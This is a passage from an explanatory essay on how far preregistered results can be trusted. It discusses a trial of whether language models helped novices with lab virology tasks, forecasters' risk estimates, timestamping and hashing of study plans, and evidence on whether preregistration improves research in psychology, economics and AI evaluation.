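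After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the registered result has the same upper limit by coincidence). The probability of some benefit is about 86%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because the estimate also uses results from the tasks on which the group with language models did better. This is reasonable if language models help about equally with different tasks. If they help with growing cells but give bad advice about DNA, the average hides that difference, which matters most because a person needs to succeed at both.

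The pooled estimate is useful for planning a new trial, but it doesn't replace the registered result. Active Site's summary makes the two easy to confuse, because it follows the success rates for the core tasks with a range of 0.69 to 2.4 times for the models' effect. That range comes from the later pooled analysis, and the registered comparison gave a much wider range.

The researchers had also registered an intermediate milestone for each task. More people in the model group reached it in three of the four main tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The researchers then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has normally passed the first four. A few more people starting each task could put a group ahead at nearly every later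 step. In a statistical model that allows for this ordering, the probability that the AI models helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

### What the researchers changed along the way

Hong and colleagues made several amendments after the trial started. On the second day, they added an easier standard for the introductory task, because few people were passing it and everyone had to pass it to reach the core tasks. Anyone still failing on the tenth day could move on. They also lowered a minimum quantity in the DNA task before anyone had submitted a sample, because the equipment could not easily produce the original amount.

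Two later changes affected the primary outcome directly. In one, the researchers lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus to a fifth of its original value after the eight weeks were over. They explained that participants had received too little material to reach the original threshold, and they matched the new one to what their own staff could achieve. This was a serious deviation because the results already existed, but the researchers did not yet know which results came from which group, so they could not have picked a threshold that favoured one of them. Reporting the primary outcome under both thresholds would show whether the change affected the result.

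The second change was to the statistical test. The original registration specified a z-test, which relies on the normal curve. Because so few people had succeeded, the later statistical plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which does not. The change makes no practical difference for the primary outcome, but it moved the trial's most favourable secondary result from just below the 5% threshold to just above it. That result was for growing cells, where 53 of 77 people succeeded against 42 of 76, and the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.042. The researchers chose the new test before they could know which group it would help. Had they switched in the opposite direction after seeing the groups, readers would have had good reason to suspect p-hacking.

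### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of them from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete all three core tasks.

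The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, though the order stayed the same in more than 75% of resampled data sets. The ranking also depends on whether one scores the predicted success rates or the relative increase from using models. The virologists were much too optimistic about beginners in general, but their medians imply that models would raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

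These forecasts came too late to affect the trial's size, because Active Site first contacted the Institute in August 2025, the trial's last month. They would have been a better guide than the pilot simulations. A trial designed to detect a rise from 12% to 27% with 90% power needs about 118 people per group, while a trial based on the superforecasters' medians needs about 280.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. To count, the outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

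Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although according to the survey's summary most forecasters slightly lowered theirs. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Forecasters also agreed more closely the second time, but the trial's results may not be the only reason, since forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

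### Would a different result have changed anything?

The survey also asked forecasters to estimate outbreak risk given various results from a future trial of the same design and size. If 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The primary outcome could therefore affect decisions that depend on outbreak risk.

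By a rough calculation, such a trial might be worth up to $20 million, about ten times what Active Site's cost. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, raising its risk by 0.4 percentage points adds $4 billion in expected damage. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would remove that added risk, and there is a 1% chance that models help as much as in the 25% scenario. Without a trial, the safeguard would not be worth buying, because the expected damage is only $40 million. With a reliable trial, a government would buy it only when needed, avoiding that $40 million at an expected cost of $20 million. If the safeguard cost $5 billion, even the 25% result would not justify it, and the trial would be worth nothing for this decision. The calculation relies on the forecasters' estimates of risk, which nobody can check against experience.

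Although the trial was much too small to detect a doubling of a rare success, it was large enough to detect the difference that, according to the survey, would have doubled the forecasters' estimate of outbreak risk. A trial with about 76 people per group would detect a difference between 5% and 25% roughly 95% of the time. If the researchers had asked for the forecasters' estimates before choosing a sample size, they could have registered that difference as the smallest effect that matters.

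### Righetti's lessons

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew five lessons from it in a post for METR. The first is that careful trials take longer than AI companies usually allow between training a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. Righetti proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks used for each release still predict real performance. This approach works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

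Righetti's second lesson is that skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation, are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti puts the cost of one leading biology benchmark at about $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million.

The third lesson is that many other threats will be harder to study. To test whether AI helps expert teams design something new, researchers would have to recruit experts and decide what counts as success when no established procedure exists. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now. The pilots would also begin to answer the objection in *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* that help for experts is the better measure.

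Fourth, Righetti warns that a trial can underestimate what a model could do for someone who had learned to use it well. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The trial gives this explanation little support so far, since people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. Righetti also found the preregistered predictions a very useful reference point.

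The last lesson is that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, and think in advance about which result would trigger them. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would now be easier to interpret, but does not propose it as a threshold.

Trials every six months would also need a registered plan for combining their results. With the same size and baseline, each trial would again miss most moderate benefits. Combining several trials could reveal them, but each would test different models, so the combined result would be an average over models that people may no longer use.

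### Later challenges to the result

Results were very different for computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight biology benchmarks. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. Only ten people did the multiple-choice and written tasks, over two months, while another 47 with programming experience did the longer computer tasks, usually one each. These results are compatible with Active Site's trial because answering a question about a procedure is a different outcome from carrying it out.

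One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another, that the models often gave bad advice. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. In the original data, 56 people requested the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 also requested incorrect materials, and some then used them.

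By the new count, only 29 people used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. Choosing materials and a method takes no manual skill, so better advice could have prevented many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, and expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

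Their reanalysis does not change the registered result. They recoded the outcomes after the trial's results were public, and their counts cover only the model group, so the counts can't show how much the models helped compared with the internet. The counts also don't show that the people with the wrong materials would have succeeded with the right ones. But they do make it risky to apply a result about mid-2025 models to current ones.

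Active Site intends to repeat the trial. After seeing the first results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the model group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. With about 76 people per group, a repeat would almost certainly be too small to distinguish 7% from the 6.6% who succeeded with the internet alone.

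## How far can a reader trust a preregistered result?

Readers who doubt Active Site's result can compare the paper with the trial's registration on AsPredicted, which dated the record and did not let the researchers change it. Many AI papers described as preregistered give readers much less to check, because the only evidence of when the authors wrote the plan is a file they control.

### Who vouches for the date

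A public registry timestamps each plan itself and keeps a copy. One example is the AEA RCT Registry, which the American Economic Association runs for randomised trials. Its entry for *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics* lists a plan that the researchers uploaded on 21 June 2024 and an addendum from 4 February 2025, so readers can see that the plan changed and when.

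Several AI teams in 2026 relied instead on git, a program that records each change to a project. Git stamps each change with the time on the user's own computer, which the user can set to anything. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) lists a date for every registration but warns that, for this reason, the dates are "not independently anchored". *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls its git timestamp an "immutable mark", which claims too much. Its team also wrote a program to block publication of any result that lacked an earlier registration, but discloses that the program was apparently never connected.

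The *LuthorSQL* (2026) team, which built a model that turns questions into database queries, kept all its registrations in private files. The team saved one registration at 12:12 a.m. and its first result at 12:19, and first saved two others together with their results. The team discloses this and plans to use an external registry in future.

### What a hash proves, step by step

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. With SHA-256, the method most of these teams use, changing one comma in a plan gives a completely different code, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. A team can therefore fix a plan without revealing it:

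1. The team finishes the plan and calculates its hash.
2. It publishes the hash, or sends it to a service that records the time, and keeps the plan private.
3. After the study, it releases the plan.
4. A reader calculates the hash of the released plan. If it matches the earlier one, the plan existed in exactly that form at the recorded time.

Only step 2 establishes the date. If the hash first appears in the finished paper, it shows only that the released plan is the one the team hashed, which could have happened the day before publication. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how AI personas drift during long coding sessions, states that its hashes establish "document integrity" and that the evidence of timing is the dates written in the documents themselves. Two of the 15 documents were still drafts awaiting a signature.

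Readers also can't verify when the plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) was frozen, because the team recorded the time, 09:16 UTC on 26 October 2026, only in a private project. Zhang gives readers exact instructions for recalculating the hashes of five registrations, but a matching hash doesn't show when a registration was made.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* gives much stronger evidence of when its plan was written. Its team had the plan timestamped under RFC 3161, a standard by which an outside authority signs a hash together with the time. The team also used OpenTimestamps, a free service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. To backdate the plan, the team would have had to defeat both systems. The paper reprints the sealed text unaltered, including three statements that had since become outdated. *Certifying Compressed Language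 Models* (2026) also reprints its four protocols in full, with dated amendments, so readers can compare plan and result without searching through a software project.

A tool called PRML packages these steps for AI evaluations. It puts nine fields describing the planned test into one file, hashes the file and obtains an outside timestamp. The resulting receipt shows only that the file existed at that time. PRML's developer, who is raising money for it on the funding site Manifund, says a receipt shows that the pass mark was set before the run, but not that the result is correct. The claim about the pass mark is too strong for now because, as the developer acknowledges, PRML can't yet link a registered file to the run that produced the result.

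One assurance firm told the developer that its own assessment plan already sets the criteria before testing begins. That may be enough for a client who agreed to the criteria and kept a copy, but other readers still have to trust the firm's claim.

| Record | Who sets the date | What a reader can confirm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The registry | What the plan said on that date | Thomas and colleagues |
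| Hash with an outside timestamp | The timestamp service | The same, once the team releases the plan | *Does the way we write a theory change the program* |
| Hash in the team's own files | The team | That the released plan is the one the team hashed | Fukushima |
| Private version history | The team | Nothing until the team opens it, and then only the team's own dates | *LuthorSQL* |

In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), the author hashed the plan after a pilot and programmed the main study not to run if the plan had changed. The author calls this an analysis plan "locked in advance" rather than a preregistration, because no public registry held it. More papers should make that distinction, since readers take "preregistered" to mean that they can check when the plan was fixed.

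Freezing the prediction file locally still helps the team, because researchers who have to reread their prediction can't easily misremember it. Readers can rely on the file only if they trust the team not to have altered it.

### What even a perfect timestamp leaves open

Suppose the help-line team sends its plan to an independent timestamp service on Tuesday. The timestamp proves that the plan existed on Tuesday, but not that the data came later. The team could have run both models on Monday, and an evaluation that finishes in seven minutes may leave no trace that an outsider can see.

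The team could also have registered other plans. It compares the models on five measures, and either model can do better on each, so there are 2⁵, or 32, possible patterns of results. The team could write a plan predicting each pattern, have all 32 timestamped, and after the study release only the one that got all five right. Readers would have no sign of the other 31, because a hash reveals nothing about a file's contents.

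A public registry makes it harder to register several plans and report only the one that worked, provided every entry eventually becomes public under the researchers' names. The Open Science Framework lets a registration stay private for at most four years and leaves a visible notice if researchers withdraw it. AsPredicted gives less protection because it lets entries stay private indefinitely. On either service, researchers could still spread their plans over several accounts, though that would be deliberate fraud.

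Nor can a timestamp rule out trial runs. The team may have tried 50 prompts before Tuesday and registered the one that worked best.

### Exploring first and registering the winner

Critics of preregistration often point out that a team can explore its data before registering a prediction. This is harmless as long as the registered test uses data that the exploration did not touch. Suppose two models are equally safe, but the team has found a set-up that favours the newer one by luck. If it registers that set-up and reruns it on the same 200 prompts at temperature 0, the models will give nearly the same answers as before, so the prediction will almost certainly succeed. If it uses fresh prompts, the chance of a significant result in the predicted direction is only 2.5%.

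The simplest safeguard is for teams to disclose their trial runs. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* lists the trial calls made before each test and explains what happened to the outputs. Most of the calls either used items outside the test set or were left out of the analysis, but six that checked the format of one experiment used the final protocol and were kept in the data. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* used different images and videos for the pilot and the main study. The pilot also exposed a statistically wrong rule that had cut the eligible video clips to 3,043. The author removed the rule and reran the pilot before freezing the plan.

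Readers have to trust what a team discloses about its runs before registration, but logs could support the disclosure. A company that sells access to a model has records of each customer's requests, and a team could publish the records of its own requests for the weeks before registration. These records would not cover runs under another account or on a downloaded model.

Readers can trust a preregistered result most when the data could not have existed at registration. Thomas and colleagues, for example, registered their study before the release of the model it would use. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* used a weaker safeguard, sealing its plan before anyone had generated the random numbers that assigned samples to conditions. This proves that the final data set didn't exist yet, but the team could have rehearsed the experiment on the same model with other random numbers.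 Using an unreleased model also prevents rehearsals, at least by anyone outside the company building it.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

A firmly dated plan is of little use if researchers depart from it and nobody notices. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked all 27 studies that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none.

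Olmo van den Akker and colleagues examined 300 preregistered psychology studies. They found that plans often lacked methodological detail and that researchers often deviated from them without saying so, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. Plans written on longer, more detailed templates were usually more complete. Vague plans are also a problem because a team that has registered only "we will exclude low-quality answers" can exclude almost anything without deviating.

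Preregistration has similar problems in economics and political science. *Pre-Analysis Plans* (2021) assessed 195 plans from 2011 to 2016 and compared 93 of them with the resulting papers. The plans varied widely in how clear they were and how closely researchers followed them.

Some registered results never appear. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, traced 5,057 hypotheses from 317 economics studies registered between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% had publicly available results. Of the available results, 64% were null, and there was little evidence that null results were more likely to be missing. The team then ran a randomised trial of ways to recover the missing results. Contacting authors directly raised the share with results by 6.2 percentage points, while making authors aware of the problem had no significant effect.

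These studies registered an average of about 16 hypotheses each. When a plan lists that many without naming a primary outcome, some could still easily appear to be supported by chance.

Readers can also be misled by a plan that exists but has little to do with the published result. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a paper whose abstract calls the study "pre-registered". A plan was online, but according to the post, the paper's statistical evidence did not come from it, and the paper never mentioned this. The post treats the case as a success for preregistration, since anyone who opened the plan could see the mismatch. The success was limited because the journal had already published the paper.

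### Disclosing a deviation

A study that deviates from its plan can still be useful, and deviating can be better than following a faulty plan. The reader needs to know what changed, when and why, and whether the change affected the result.

*Patching the Protocol* (2026) proposes a system for handling protocol changes in experiments where a language model suggests solutions and a program checks them. Researchers would sort each change by its cause (the computing environment, feasibility or correctness) and by whether they made it before or after collecting data. They would record it in a log that allows additions but no deletions. If they claimed that a change made no difference, they would provide evidence others can check. The proposal also includes a nine-item checklist.

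A good log of changes to the plan would record both whether the data existed when each change was made and what the researchers knew at the time. Active Site's researchers, for example, lowered a threshold after the laboratory work had ended, but they still couldn't see which group the change would help.

Suppose the help-line team registers a rule that refusals count as safe answers, then decides after seeing the data to exclude refusals, which raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.11. The team should report both p-values and explain the change, even though it made the result look weaker. If the team reports only the second, readers can't tell that the conclusion depends on how the team treats refusals.

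### Could AI do the checking?

Registrations often go unexamined because comparing them with the finished papers is slow, according to the developers of *RegCheck* (2026), an open-source tool that uses language models to make the comparison. The tool is meant for authors and reviewers as well as readers, so a team could catch its own undisclosed deviations before publication. It can run entirely on the user's computer, which matters for confidential manuscripts. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines how useful such tools are for plans in economics.

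A tool that checks papers against their registrations can be accurate and still need a person to review its output. Suppose a registration contains 30 commitments and the paper breaks three of them. A tool that catches 90% of real deviations and wrongly flags 10% of the kept commitments will raise, on average, 2.7 correct alarms and 2.7 false ones. This saves a reviewer a lot of time, because they examine five or six passages instead of 30, but a journal that automatically rejected every flagged paper would treat many careful authors unfairly. The tool also can't detect deviations on points the plan never specified.

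### Do registered studies get different results?

In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. The journals' requirement and the 2007 law came later, but all 25 later trials were registered. In 12 of them, the researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If they had been free to choose their main result afterwards, about half the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

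That is suggestive, but other things changed too. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved greatly over those decades, so a new drug could add less benefit. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of registration.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is hard to explain without selection, because even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed an average power of 96% to get that many positive results, and psychology studies rarely have that much power.

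The 44% is harder to interpret. Replications, often of findings that somebody doubted, made up 41 of the registered reports, but they don't explain most of the gap, because the 30 original studies supported their hypotheses only 50% of the time. Researchers may also choose the format for their riskier ideas, because the journal will publish the result either way. Registered reports combine a fixed plan with peer review and guaranteed publication, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the plan alone.

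In 2024, Van den Akker and colleagues tested ordinary preregistration by matching 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to report fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis.

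The share of positive results can't show whether registration reduced false positives. Suppose that half of 200 hypotheses are true. Without registration, studies have 50% power and p-hacking raises the false-positive rate to 35%, so researchers report 50 true and 35 false positives. With registration, studies have 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%, so they report 80 true and 5 false positives. Both groups report 85 positive results, but 41% are wrong without registration and 6% are wrong with it. These numbers are invented, and the real registered studies may have been no more reliable than their matches.

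Economists have evidence that the content of a registration matters. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from published randomised trials. If nobody selects results, those that barely reach significance should be about as common as those that barely miss it, so an excess of barely significant results suggests p-hacking or selective publication. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced this excess, and noted that many registrations were too vague to constrain anyone. The signs of selection were weaker when researchers had also filed an analysis plan. But researchers choose whether to write a detailed plan, and those who do may be more careful anyway.

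The most recent comparison covers animal experiments. *PREreview of Preregistration Works* (Mody, Zahara and colleagues, 2026) reviews a preprint that scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they reported basic information. The average was 0.794 for 22 preregistered papers, 0.637 for 13 other papers by the same authors, and 0.593 for 20 others from the same journals. Including the same authors' other papers is a sensible way to try to hold the kind of researcher constant.

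Mody and colleagues nevertheless object to the preprint's title, which begins "Preregistration Works". The sample is small, and authors may have improved their reporting over time or registered only their more rigorous studies. The score also measures whether a paper reports what the researchers did, which is only loosely related to whether its conclusions are true. The reviewers wanted the preprint to give more attention to its finding that researchers had not disclosed 21.5% of their deviations and had justified only 3.4%. They also point out that the scoring instructions in the preprint's own registration were updated, and that it is unclear whether this happened before or after scoring began.

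All of these comparisons have the same weakness, because nobody assigned researchers at random to register or not. If careful researchers are more likely to register, their results would be more reliable even if registration did nothing. Matching studies by topic, journal or author removes some of the differences between registered and unregistered studies, but can't remove those that nobody measured.

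A more direct test would be whether other teams can repeat the results. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported that 16 new findings from four laboratories had replicated at a high rate, and credited practices including preregistration and large samples. The study had no comparison group working without those practices. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the researchers had said they preregistered analyses that they had not preregistered. The episode is awkward for advocates of preregistration, although critics found the problem by checking what the team had registered.

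### What the critics say

Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that registering a test doesn't strengthen its link to a theory. Advocates often make the milder claim that writing a plan makes researchers think harder. Szollosi and colleagues saw little reason to expect this to produce better theories, because someone with a poor theory can fill in a template as easily as someone with a good one.

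The evidence partly supports them. The larger samples and more frequent power analyses in van den Akker's comparison suggest that people who register plan their methods more carefully, but these findings don't show that their theories are better. The objection also matters less for many AI evaluations than for psychology. The help-line company wants to know how often a model gives unsafe advice, and it can use a reliable answer without a theory of why the model does so.

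The psychologist Luke Conway criticizes preregistration more broadly in *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (2026). Conway had earlier cited the comparison of 193 pairs of studies as evidence that registration doesn't improve scientific reporting, and asked its defenders for their best evidence. After reading what they sent, Conway accepts that preregistration can play a small, valuable role in quality control, but calls the idea of making it central to science "unverified" at best. Conway argues that advocates exaggerate psychology's replication problem, measure the wrong outcomes, and treat one registered study as worth more than hundreds of unregistered ones.

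Conway is right that most of the evidence uses indirect outcomes. The claim that there was little to fix is less convincing, because the 96% success rate in ordinary psychology papers is evidence of heavy selection even if one distrusts the replication projects.

The weight a registered study deserves depends on how biased the unregistered ones are. Suppose the true effect is 2 points and selective reporting adds 4 points to every unregistered estimate. Averaging 500 of those estimates gives a precise but wrong answer of 6. A single registered study that estimates 3 points, give or take 3, is much less precise but closer to the truth. However, readers seldom know the size of the bias, and a single study can be far off by chance. So it is reasonable to give the 500 studies less weight, but much harder to justify ignoring them.

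In *The Case Against Registered Reports*, a column for *AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen reviews the arguments against using registered reports in AI and, despite the title, concludes that he is "not able to build any case" against them. One argument is that AI research is mostly theoretical, but Gundersen and a colleague had found in an earlier survey that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. When Gundersen checked the 20 leading AI journals, none offered registered reports, though 18 encouraged authors to share code and data.

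Gundersen identifies practical obstacles to registered reports. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with a single round of review, while a registered report needs one round before the experiment and another after it. Researchers could also lose credit for a new idea because of the delay. Neither problem applies to ordinary preregistration, which involves no reviewers and can take an afternoon.

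### Has anyone measured the effect on AI evaluations?

The comparisons above cover heart trials, psychology, economics and animal research, but not AI evaluations, so they can't show how much preregistration improves the reliability of an AI evaluation.

The experiment by Thomas and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of whether preregistration makes results more trustworthy. It tested one registration procedure by measuring how often deliberate p-hacks failed on the next model. It didn't compare teams that register with teams that don't, and chance could explain much of the result on one of its two tasks. AI papers with registered predictions provide another kind of evidence. Fukushima, for example, published a prediction that failed outright, which at least shows that some researchers report their failures. But nobody knows what the same researchers would have published without a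 registration.

A comparison would also need enough registered evaluations to study. PRML's developer reports on Manifund that a project called Evaluation Cards found its preregistration field filled in for none of 635 benchmarks. An empty field doesn't prove that no plan existed, and the developer has a commercial interest in the lack of preregistration. The developer also read 29 published case studies from a Singapore programme that asks companies testing AI systems to publish their pass marks, and could work out the rule for passing in only three.
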